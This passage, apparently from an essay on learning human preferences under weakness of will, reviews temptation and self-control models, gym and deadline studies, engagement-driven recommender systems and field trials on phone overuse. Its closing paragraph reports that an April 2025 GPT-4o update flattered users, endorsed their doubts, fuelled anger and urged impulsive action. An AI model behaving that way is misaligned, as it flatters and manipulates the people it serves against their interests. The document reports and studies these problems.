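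Holton's definition helps with the learner's problem, described in the section on present bias, of telling a change of mind from a response to new information. The runner expected to be tired and made the resolution anyway, so Tuesday's tiredness is not new information, but a broken leg would be. A learner therefore gains a lot from knowing which inclination a resolution was meant to withstand. The learner would still have to allow for foolish resolutions, such as Holton's example of going without water for two days to see what it feels like.

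### Why one ranking is not enough

Most of the models described so far assume both of Davidson's principles. In the softmax model, each option has a single number that represents how good the person thinks it is and determines how likely they are to choose it. A present-bias factor changes that number as a reward gets closer, but each option still has only one number at any given moment.

If Sam pours himself another glass four times out of five, a softmax learner with α = 1 infers that the glass is worth 1.4 more to him than abstaining. A learner that models present bias can infer that he valued it less that morning, but must still conclude that he prefers it now. Neither learner can represent Sam's remark as true, so each has to ignore it or treat it as a mistake.

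Akrasia also fits poorly with Kosoy's agency-based account, under which we would expect people to correct their errors once they recognise them. Sam recognises his error while making it and carries on, like the office worker who knows how the smell of doughnuts influences people and still buys one.

### The planner and the doer

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978), Shefrin and Thaler modelled a person as having two sets of preferences. Following the political theorist Donald McIntosh, they distinguished preferences that change over time from conflict within a person at a single moment, and argued that earlier economic models had covered only the first.

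Their model divides a person into one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. The doer in period $t$ decides how much to consume, $c_t$, and cares only about the immediate satisfaction, $Z_t(c_t)$. The planner has preferences over the satisfactions of all the doers, $V(Z_1, \dots, Z_T)$. Since the planner and the current doer exist at the same time, a person can judge by $V$ while acting on $Z_t$. (Two-system models of media use rest on a similar division.)

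In Shefrin and Thaler's model, a doer always prefers to consume more, so without restraint the first period's doer would spend all the money it could reach. A learner that mistook this spending for the planner's preference would infer that the person cares nothing about next month. The restraints people adopt are evidence of what the planner wants. Shefrin and Thaler's examples include Christmas clubs, savings schemes that limited what people could do with their money and for many years paid no interest.

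A change in preference doesn't by itself show which preference is mistaken. Someone who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner has no reason to buy fish unless they regard the afternoon preference as the right one. But a man who always orders too much when he is hungry and can smell the kitchen is sensible to phone in his order at three, because he recognises that hunger distorts his choice.

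### Temptation utility and the cost of self-control

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, proposed a model that a learner could fit to choices between menus. Each option $x$ has a commitment utility $u(x)$, which ranks options when the person can have only one of them, and a temptation utility $v(x)$, which measures how strongly the option pulls on the person when it is available. The value of a menu $A$ is

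$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y).$$

The person picks the option with the highest $u + v$. If another option is more tempting, the self-control needed to resist the most tempting one lowers the person's utility by the difference in temptation utility between that option and the chosen one.

In their example, a woman who is not yet hungry prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger. Suppose the vegetarian dish has a commitment utility of 6 and the hamburger 2, and only the hamburger is tempting.

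| Menu | Mild craving, $v = 3$ | Strong craving, $v = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | 6 | 6 |
| Hamburger only | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 6 − 3 = 3 (she eats the vegetarian dish) | 7 − 5 = 2 (she eats the hamburger) |

In both cases she would rather not have the hamburger on the menu, even with the mild craving, which she resists, because resisting lowers her utility by 3. By contrast, Beth, who walked round the doughnut shop in the restaurant grid, would have had no reason to do so if she had known she would resist. So if someone is confident of resisting a temptation and still gives something up to avoid it, that is evidence that self-control itself lowers their utility, and not just evidence of present bias.

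Suppose that under the strong craving she chooses according to the softmax formula applied to $u + v$, with α = 1. She then eats the hamburger 73 per cent of the time, and a noise-based learner infers that it is worth 1 more to her than the vegetarian dish. A learner that also sees her choose between one-dish menus in the morning can infer that the hamburger is worth 4 less. If she would give up 3 to have a mildly tempting hamburger removed from the menu, the learner can also infer the strength of the temptation. But when the craving is strong enough for her to give in, the learner can infer from her menu choices only that the temptation is at least 4.

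Strictly speaking, the woman who gives in is not akratic. Once the hamburger is available, she gets 2 from eating it and would get only 6 − 5 = 1 from resisting, so eating it is her best choice. Sam might also say he was making his best choice if abstaining felt bad enough, but he says that abstaining would be best. The model is still useful to a learner because it separates the pull of a temptation from what the person would choose without it. It also shows how to help her, because urging her to resist would make her worse off, while taking her to a restaurant without hamburgers would raise the value of her lunch from 2 to 6.

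The method works only if she isn't tempted when she chooses the menu, which is doubtful if she picks a restaurant while hungry. Gul and Pesendorfer also assume that only the most tempting item matters, although they acknowledge that temptations might add up or vary at random. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that this assumption excludes some plausible kinds of temptation. Kopylov and Noor (2016), in *Commitments and Weak Resolve*, add that people in conflict may also leave the menu unrestricted because they temporarily doubt their goals, and later give in.

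### Gym members who stay at home

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Those who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. Eighty per cent of monthly members would have saved money by paying per visit, and those without a subsidy lost about $600 on average over their whole membership.

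At $70 a month, the gym contract is cheaper than the $10-a-visit pass only for someone who goes more than seven times a month. A learner that assumed members could predict their own attendance would therefore infer that they exercise about twice a week. DellaVigna and Malmendier warn against this kind of inference. A learner given only the attendance records might wrongly infer that members care little about exercise.

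Some gym members may have chosen the flat fee to encourage themselves to go, since each visit is free once they have paid. But members predicted 9.5 visits a month and made 4.2, which suggests that many were overconfident. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is that people overestimate either their future self-control or how efficiently they will get things done.

The study is good evidence that plans and behaviour diverge, but weaker evidence of akrasia, because it didn't record what members thought on the evenings they stayed at home. Some probably judged that they needed a rest, as present bias would predict, while others may have stayed at home thinking that they ought to go. A researcher would have to ask members at the time to tell these cases apart.

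### Self-imposed deadlines and a retraction

*Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) reported what were, for two decades, the best-known experiments on self-imposed deadlines. In one, professionals on a course at MIT had to write three short papers, and some could choose their own deadlines. Late papers lost marks and early ones gained nothing, so this group had every incentive to choose the last day for all three, but only 27 per cent of them did. The group's grades averaged about 86, against almost 89 for a group whose instructor had set evenly spaced deadlines. In the other experiment, 60 people proofread three texts, and those with evenly spaced deadlines reportedly corrected almost twice as many errors as those with a single final deadline.

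These results are no longer usable. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026). In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) had shown that 18 of the 20 people in the single-deadline proofreading group made exactly as many corrections on each of the three texts as another participant. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they found that 13 grades in the MIT data departed from the rule that produced all the others, 12 of them in the hypothesis's favour. They concluded that someone had tampered with the data in both experiments. Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, found the evidence convincing and asked for the retraction. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that neither his records nor his memory could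 explain them.

Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people. About nine in ten of those who could set themselves binding deadlines did so, but deadlines of either kind had no detectable effect on errors found, lateness or earnings. Many participants never handed in the work, and even the group with the highest completion rate submitted only 52 per cent of the texts.

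So the evidence supports a demand for deadlines, but not a benefit from them. A learner can take the demand as modest evidence that people expected to put the work off and didn't want to. The evidence is only modest because the penalties were small. Participants lost $2 for each day they were late, but could never end up owing money. The result also gives a learner little reason to impose deadlines on people who ask for them. Hyndman and Bisin cite an experiment in which people earned $95 for logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. More than 60 per cent succeeded without weekly deadlines, compared with about 40 per cent with them.

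### Self-flattery and sincere judgement

All this gives some weight to what people say they ought to do, but a sceptic could reply that people don't always mean it. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare held that someone who says they ought to do something, and is able to do it but doesn't, doesn't sincerely believe they ought to. They may be using "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, to report what other people would approve of. If Hare is right, the gym member on the sofa doesn't really think they should go, and a learner should trust their attendance record over what they say.

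Some people do talk like this, but it is hard to believe that everyone does. Sam does not seem to be flattering himself, since his answer makes him look worse than defending the wine would have. A learner can estimate how often people make such statements insincerely, without settling the matter for everybody. In an invented example, suppose half of the members who stay at home judge that they should go, and 95 per cent of these say so when asked. If 70 per cent of the others say the same because it sounds good, hearing it raises the probability that a member really judges so from 50 to only 58 per cent. If an anonymous questionnaire reduced that 70 per cent to 20, the probability would rise to 83 per cent.

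A statement is better evidence when the person gives something up to back it. Ariely and Wertenbroch's paper cites 1998 research by Wertenbroch in which shoppers gave up quantity discounts on goods they might be tempted to consume too much of. If Sam buys half-bottles at a higher price per glass, the self-flattery explanation becomes less plausible, although he may just have limited fridge space.

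A sincere judgement can still be wrong. Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always thought it best to finish a doctorate in chemistry, but who is restless and unhappy and whose talents don't suit the work. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgement but does what she has most reason to do. Arpaly concludes that a person's best judgement is "just another belief." A value learner can therefore treat what people say they should do as evidence about their reflective preference, but not as its definition. Emily's years of unhappiness are also evidence, and they favour quitting over finishing the doctorate.

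People can also adjust their judgement to fit what they are doing. Alison McIntyre points out that someone may decide, while breaking a resolution, that it wasn't worth keeping. If Sam did this, he would say that the wine was a good idea, and a learner that relied on what he said while drinking would infer that he valued it. The learner would be right about Sam if he spoke honestly and wrong if he made excuses, even if he had resolved that morning not to drink in both cases. This is a good reason to record resolutions before people are tempted.

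Regret comes after the temptation has passed, but it is also biased. By the time someone feels sluggish from a doughnut, the pleasure is over, so they may regret a doughnut that was worth eating. Regret is more informative if the person remembers the pleasure and still wishes they had chosen differently. It is even more informative if they then act on it, for example by asking the waiter not to bring the dessert menu next time.

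## Recommender systems that treat engagement as preference

A recommender system picks the posts, videos or films that an app shows to each person. It learns what people value mostly from what they do on the app, so it seldom receives evidence of regret. Someone who watches short videos until one in the morning while thinking they should go to bed leaves much the same record as someone who is enjoying them.

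### How a feed learns what to show

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that ranks most of what LinkedIn shows its 1.2 billion members. After the system gathers candidate posts, a neural network takes in up to 1,000 posts that the member saw recently, along with how the member responded to each. For every candidate, the network predicts how likely the member is to dwell on the post beyond a set time, and how likely they are to like, comment on or share it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and ranks the posts by the total. If the weights were 1 for a long dwell and 5 for a like, comment or share, a post with probabilities of 40 and 2 per cent would score 0.5 and rank below one with probabilities of 30 and 5 per cent, which would score 0.55. LinkedIn's engineers judged the system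 by comparing it with the old one on live traffic, where it raised time spent by 2.10 per cent.

The code that X published for its feed predicts 15 actions, from likes and dwell time to blocks and reports, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. *Beyond a Scalar* (Liu, 2026) notes that short-video apps rely mainly on watch time. Likes and comments are sparse, while every video shown produces a watch time. Engineers know that watch time is distorted. Longer videos collect more of it simply by being longer, a problem that *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) discusses. But correcting for length doesn't separate the videos people were glad to watch from the ones they couldn't stop watching.

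A platform treats engagement as preference when it puts a video first because it expects someone to watch that video longest. Predicting the viewing time does not by itself require that assumption. *FlexRec* (2026) makes the assumption openly, using the share of a video that someone watched "as a proxy for user interest". This amounts to treating any gap between viewing time and interest as noise. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) objects that such signals disproportionately record fast, emotional reactions, which would be a systematic error, not noise. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) avoids the assumption by estimating how much Netflix's recommender adds to viewing without making precise claims about whether viewers are better off.

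### Two systems in one session

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl. A well-meaning host who relies on what the guest ate could make things worse.

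Their model divides a person into an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2, much as Shefrin and Thaler divided a person into doers and a planner. System 2's preferences count as the person's real ones. The person goes through a stream of items, and four numbers determine what happens:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item that system 2 still wants.
- $W$ is what the person would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
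- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants another.
- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the person takes the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this *moreishness*.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 still wants more. The person takes one item, then a second with probability $q$, a third with probability $q^2$, and so on, which adds up to $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Each is worth $\bar v - W$ after subtracting the value of the time. In the second phase, system 2 has had enough, but the person can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. They take one unwanted item with probability $p$, a second with probability $p^2$, and so on, or $p/(1-p)$ on average. These items have no value and each costs $W$ in lost time. The expected session length $T$ and net utility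 $S$ are therefore

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If the expected net utility is negative, the person doesn't open it, and both quantities are zero.

### Longer sessions, until the person quits

Suppose $W = 1$, $\bar v = 3$ and $q = 0.5$. System 2 then wants two items on average, and the session would be worth 4 without system 1.

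| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | none (a visit would last 7.7) | 0 (a visit would be worth −1.7) |

A platform might keep testing slightly more moreish versions of its feed and adopt whichever lengthens sessions. Every test up to a moreishness of $p = 0.8$ would look like a success, but slightly beyond that, the person would delete the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are longest exactly where the person's utility is zero, which means the feed leaves them no better off than having no feed.

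The platform in the model wants only to please its users, but it observes how long they stay and not what they gain. The argument therefore doesn't depend on advertising. Changing who is in charge wouldn't help either, because a browser plug-in that a well-meaning outsider wrote to re-rank the feed using people's past activity would also favour whatever kept them on the platform.

At $p = 0.75$, the person carries on four times for every time they leave. A softmax learner with α = 1 would infer that another item is worth 1.4 more than leaving, although system 2 didn't want three of the five items. No amount of session data would correct this, because the learner couldn't use it to distinguish this person from one with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.75$. Session length depends on $p$ and $q$ in the same way, so swapping them leaves the probability of every length unchanged. The average session still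 lasts five items, but it is worth 7 instead of 1.

An agency-based learner would attribute almost no agency to the person for scrolling, and just as little for wanting to stop after two items, because a short program could do either.

The prediction that people quit holds only if they know what a visit will be worth. Someone who misjudged their scrolling as badly as DellaVigna and Malmendier's gym members misjudged their attendance might never leave. If $p$ were 0.85 and the person believed it was 0.5, they would expect to gain 3 from each visit but would lose 1.7. The platform's data would show long sessions and no one leaving. So the fact that most users stay is weak evidence that a feed is good for them.

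### When engagement is a good guide

When system 1 plays no part and all items have equal value, longer sessions mean happier people. Kleinberg and his co-authors show that this holds approximately if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. Suppose $p$ never exceeds 0.05 and the average value stays within 0.1 of 3. If the best feed produces sessions of five items, worth about 10 in total, then the most engaging feed gives the person at most 1.2 less value.

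Some moreishness can also benefit users. A gripping film is harder to turn off than a dull one, and often better. If value rises with moreishness, so that $\bar v = 3 + 2p$ in the earlier example, net utility rises from 4 at $p = 0$ to 5 at $p = 0.5$. It then falls, reaching zero at about $p = 0.88$, where sessions last nine or ten items. A platform that started with dull content and maximised engagement would therefore help its users for a while before harming them.

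Engagement can mislead even when nobody is hooked. Someone looking up how to fix a tap may find the answer in two short videos worth 5 each, a net gain of 8 after subtracting 1 per video for the time spent. A padded series might take five videos worth 2 each, for a net gain of 5. The series is more engaging because it takes longer to give people what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed is worse than the best one, it is more moreish or it holds people's interest for longer with items of lower value.

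A platform needs other evidence to tell which situation it is in, and could get it by surveying people after sessions of different lengths. The two people with average sessions of five items would give very different answers. With $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.5$, a three-item session is worth 2.2 on average and a ten-item session −1.5. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.75$, they are worth 3.8 and 14.5. A modest number of honest answers could therefore distinguish the two cases, which is impossible from session records alone, however many the platform has.

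The number of visitors is also informative, because people with better things to do leave first. If $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, everyone whose time elsewhere is worth between 1.2 and 2 stops visiting, while the sessions of those who remain grow from three items to five. A platform that looked only at session length would count this as an improvement.

Design changes such as suggested breaks can test whether content is moreish. A break gives system 2 a chance to end the session, so if many people leave at that point, the content was probably moreish. This test doesn't always work on real feeds. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that sleep reminders on a short-video platform led people to use it more, apparently by improving the match between videos and viewers.

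In a version of the model where people choose from several thumbnails, each extra thumbnail gives system 2 a better selection but also gives system 1 another chance to take over. If each thumbnail has a 20 per cent chance of triggering system 1, five have a 67 per cent chance. Maximising engagement tends to produce too many thumbnails, although Kleinberg and his co-authors construct a case where it produces too few.

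### Enrichment and temptation

How long people stay matters most on an endless feed. On Netflix or YouTube, people also choose what to watch, and Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model that choice. Each item has an *enrichment*, the value a person gets from consuming it, and a *temptation*, its immediate appeal. The person takes the option with the highest choice score,

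$$\lambda_C \times \text{enrichment} + (1-\lambda_C) \times \text{temptation},$$

where $\lambda_C$, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to enrichment when choosing. One of the options is always something off the platform, such as studying or going to bed. Unlike in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, resisting a temptation costs nothing here. The harm comes only from giving in.

Recommending the most enriching option does no good if the person picks something else, so the platform has to consider what else the person could choose. For example, one of the three researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, and returned the DVD unwatched after four months. The same researcher finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

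Anwar and colleagues propose a *locally greedy* rule. For each item, the platform estimates the person's expected enrichment if it recommends that item, allowing for the chance that they do something else instead. It recommends the item with the highest estimate and repeats the calculation in the next round. In an invented example, suppose $\lambda_C = 0.25$ and the alternative has a choice score of 4.75. That alternative could be an online casino (enrichment 1, temptation 6) or revision for an exam (enrichment 10, temptation 3).

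| Recommendation | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Result if the alternative is the casino | Result if it is revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 2 | 3.75 | 1 (declined) | 10 (declined) |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 2 | 2 |

The popular science show is best for the gambler, while the documentary is best for the student because the student won't watch it. Adding the cat video to either list would do harm, since both people would choose it. The gambler and the student behave identically on the platform because their alternatives to using it have the same choice score. To tell them apart, the platform has to ask what they would otherwise be doing and how much they value it.

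Anwar and his co-authors prove that the locally greedy rule is optimal over any number of rounds if the platform knows everything except which alternative the person has at the moment. The platform doesn't have to plan ahead because, in the model, watching something has no later effect except removing that item from the list. If each video strengthened the appetite for the next, as cigarettes do in Becker and Murphy's model, the rule could fail.

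In practice the platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation, and for this it uses ratings as well as choices. A rating depends on the same two quantities but gives enrichment a different weight, $\lambda_F$. The crucial assumption is that $\lambda_F > \lambda_C$: people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it, because rating involves more reflection. If $R$ is the score behind a person's rating and $C$ the choice score, then

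$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{(1-\lambda_C)\,R - (1-\lambda_F)\,C}{\lambda_F - \lambda_C}.$$

So the learner raises its estimate for items that people rate highly but seldom choose, and lowers it for items they choose often but rate poorly. It estimates the weights along with everything else.

Anwar and his co-authors first tried the rule on 1,000 simulated users, where it beat recommending by ratings, clicks, enrichment alone and temptation alone. When the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, recommending by clicks also beat recommending by ratings, because tempting recommendations kept people away from the less enriching alternatives.

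They then used MovieLens, a website where people rate films. The dataset has 32 million ratings from about 201,000 users, but it doesn't record which films the site recommended or which recommendations users chose. The researchers therefore simulated the choices. They assumed that people watched films in the order they rated them, reconstructed what a ratings-based recommender would have offered, and counted films outside their sample as off-platform alternatives. They also assumed that ratings reflect enrichment alone, so that $\lambda_F = 1$. Over 50 simulated rounds, their rule produced more enrichment than recommending by ratings or by clicks.

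This test is weaker evidence than its use of real data would suggest. The viewers were simulated from the model itself, with parameters that the researchers had estimated and then treated as true. Under those conditions, the theorem already implies that the rule should perform better. The test shows that the method can run on real ratings, but not that it would make real viewers better off.

### If ratings do not measure enrichment

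The ratings and choices alone don't determine which quantity is enrichment and which is temptation. If the two labels are swapped and each weight is replaced with one minus itself, the model fits exactly as well. Only the assumption that $\lambda_F > \lambda_C$ rules out the swapped version, and this is another of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said a learner would need. If the two weights were equal, the ratings would give the same information as the choices, and the formula would divide by zero. If people weighed temptation more when rating than when choosing, perhaps because they tap a star while still excited, the learner would mistake temptation for enrichment and base its recommendations on it.

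The MovieLens test requires much more than the inequality. Suppose people give enrichment a weight of 0.4 when they rate, which is still above 0.25. The cat video then gets a rating score of 5.6 and the documentary 4.8, so a learner that treated ratings as a measure of enrichment alone would rank the cat video first.

Ratings may also reflect what people think a film deserves, rather than enrichment or temptation. In 2017 Netflix replaced its five stars with a thumbs up or down after finding that ratings had little to do with what people watched. "The implicit signal of your behavior is more important," a vice president said (The Washington Times, 2017). His example, in Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017), was someone who gives five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to an Adam Sandler film. Such a viewer may think a serious documentary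 deserves five stars, whether or not they gained anything from it. A learner using Anwar's model would attribute the gap between ratings and viewing to temptation. It would then recommend worthy films to people who get little from them, and would treat their reluctance to watch as weakness.

More recent MovieLens data give some support to using ratings as evidence of preference. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared people's forecasts of how they would rate unseen films with the ratings they later gave. The correlation was 0.69, against 0.34 for the site's own predictions and at most 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. Ratings therefore reflect something personal and fairly stable that people know about themselves. That may not be what they would want on reflection, since people could also forecast ratings shaped by their own snobbery. The paper also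 cites evidence that ratings drift towards whatever prediction a site displays. It found that 98.8 per cent of requests for a forecast went unanswered, so a learner that depends on forecasts will have far fewer of them than clicks.

### Steering a feed

People who notice that a feed has misread them can try to retrain it by refusing what they don't want. Shirali (2025) works out how far ahead they must look for this to be worthwhile in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. In his model, a user's system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and system 1 decides for how long. The platform recommends whatever it expects to hold people longest.

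One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs keep this listener on the app longer, so playing them benefits the platform. If enough users share the listener's taste, the platform starts with calm music, because they would probably refuse the singer too often. If most users want the singer, the listener has to refuse the singer's songs to reveal a different taste, and goes without music in the meantime.

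Let a calm song be worth $r_b$ and one by the singer $r_a$, which is smaller. The listener discounts each further recommendation by an ordinary discount factor δ. Accepting the singer every time is worth $r_a/(1-\delta)$. Refusing once brings nothing now and calm music from then on, worth $\delta r_b/(1-\delta)$. Refusing is better if δ is greater than $r_a/r_b$, or equivalently if

$$\frac{1}{1-\delta} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}.$$

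The left side is the listener's horizon, roughly the number of recommendations they take into account. If a calm song is worth 1 and the singer's 0.8, the horizon must exceed five for the listener to reject the singer's songs. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts every song, and the platform keeps treating them as someone who wants the singer. If the singer's songs are worth 0.95, the horizon must exceed 20, though the listener then loses little by accepting them.

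Shirali finds that a button to express disinterest helps, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose the singer's songs hold the listener twice as long as calm ones. The listener can press the button and still accept the singer almost half the time, since the platform then gains no more from the singer than from calm music. The listener therefore gives up less to send the signal, and the required horizon falls from five to about three. Users can also act together. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses groups who agree to give positive ratings to items they would otherwise have left at zero, and finds that a platform paid by engagement gains from this, so it has little reason to resist.

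Shirali's model assumes that users know what each kind of item is worth to them and that the platform knows how each type of user behaves. It also assumes that people have a steady discount rate, which overstates how willing those who most need to steer their recommendations are to do so. For a listener with a present-bias factor β of 0.5, refusing the singer now instead of at the next song means giving up 0.8 in immediate value to get a calm song one step sooner, which is worth at most 0.5 to them. However far ahead they look, they always prefer to wait until the next song to start refusing.

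## Field evidence on compulsive use, and ways to correct for it

A present-biased listener who keeps putting off retraining a feed might still agree today to a restriction that starts tomorrow. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered phone users such a restriction and measured how much they then used their phones.

### The digital addiction trial

The three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through social media advertisements in 2020 and had them install an Android app that recorded screen time. The analysis covers the 1,933 who stayed to the end and their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, the average participant spent 153 minutes a day on these.

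Some participants, chosen at random, received a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. In a separate random draw, some received a tool for setting daily limits on each app, with any change taking effect the next day. A further draw determined whether people who reached a limit could extend it immediately, after a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all.

The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. The bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less now therefore makes people use them less later, as in Becker and Murphy's model of addiction. People also form habits they are glad of, so this effect alone is not evidence of error. The response to the payment isn't evidence of error either. It suggests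 that people valued much of this time at less than $2.50 an hour, but they may still have valued it at more than zero.

The limits are better evidence, because someone who expects to stick to their plans gains nothing by setting a limit. Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 89 per cent set at least one that was tight enough to restrict their use, and 78 per cent still had one in the final weeks. Access to the tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks, and participants would give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks. A noise-based learner with only the phone logs would infer that these people had come to like the apps less.

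Allcott and colleagues then fitted an explicit-bias model with terms for temptation and habit. In the model, self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the measured effect of the limits because it includes the long-run effect of habit. The bonus results allow a rough estimate of that effect. For each minute that people cut during the paid weeks, they used the apps about 0.34 minutes less in the next three weeks and 0.21 minutes less in the three after that. If the effect keeps fading at the same rate, a permanent cut of 22 minutes eventually grows to about 42.

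By this reasoning, the effect of the limits should have grown during the trial, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that participants lost some motivation. That is plausible, but it makes the 31 per cent less certain than the 16 per cent they measured directly.

The estimate could also be too low, because the model assumes that limits removed self-control problems entirely. The limits people set would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day across all apps, but the actual effect was smaller, mainly because people extended their limits. Some presumably gave in to temptation, while others had a good reason, such as a message that needed an answer. A delay may help separate the two, since someone who asks for more time 20 minutes ahead is less likely to be choosing under temptation. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment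 with 280 people in which a short wait before an app opened, with the option not to open it, reduced openings by 57 per cent over six weeks. But a wait may also put off people who wanted to use the app.

Participants knew about the bonus three weeks before it began. A forward-looking addict would have started cutting down at once to make the paid weeks easier, as some mothers did when their state announced a higher cigarette tax. The phone users cut their use by only 5 minutes a day, 12 per cent of what the model predicts for such a person. Yet they accurately forecast the lasting effect of the bonus. They seem to know about the habit but to ignore it when they pick up the phone.

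The effect varies widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A learner that took 31 per cent off everybody's use would be wrong about most participants. The brief also puts the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can value an app even if they use it more than they want to.

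The size of the effect is uncertain because the participants chose to join, the pandemic had just begun, and the researchers walked people through setting limits that matched their own ideal. Short videos have also become far more common since the study. Reweighting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate. Other researchers have found that people sometimes accept commitments out of confusion or to please the experimenter, but this better explains why someone would agree to a commitment once than why people kept their limits for 12 weeks.

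The bonus raised an index of well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no detectable effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Well-being also rose by 0.09 standard deviations in an earlier experiment in which people gave up Facebook for four weeks, and by about 0.05 in a later one with Facebook or Instagram. The trial's evidence that people wanted to use their phones less is therefore stronger than its evidence that doing so made them happier.

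### What Twitter users wanted to see

Screen time does not show which posts people would rather have missed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

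The tweets ranked by engagement made readers angrier than the most recent tweets did, by 0.27 standard deviations, and also slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. Overall, readers said they wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted, out of a pool of about twenty. This feed contained less anger and less hostility between political sides than the engagement feed, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A learner that switched from clicks to stated preferences would thus have reduced one possible error and perhaps strengthened another, the wish to hear only from one's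 own side. It is unclear whether that wish is an error. Some readers might on reflection want to hear civil opponents, but the pool may have contained few of them.

Another audit of Twitter, by Paul Bouchaud and colleagues, also found that the ranking favoured emotional content. Results from other platforms are less consistent. On Facebook, Amanda Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference showed people less content from their own race or religion than ranking by engagement did. This is the reverse of the political pattern on Twitter. An experiment during the 2020 American election gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how they felt about the other political side.

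Chronological feeds are also a poor stand-in for what people want. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that, in the 2020 experiment, chronological feeds raised the share of untrustworthy content by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. They point out that the ordinary feeds used measures of quality as well as engagement, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of engagement.

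### A chatbot trained on approval

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

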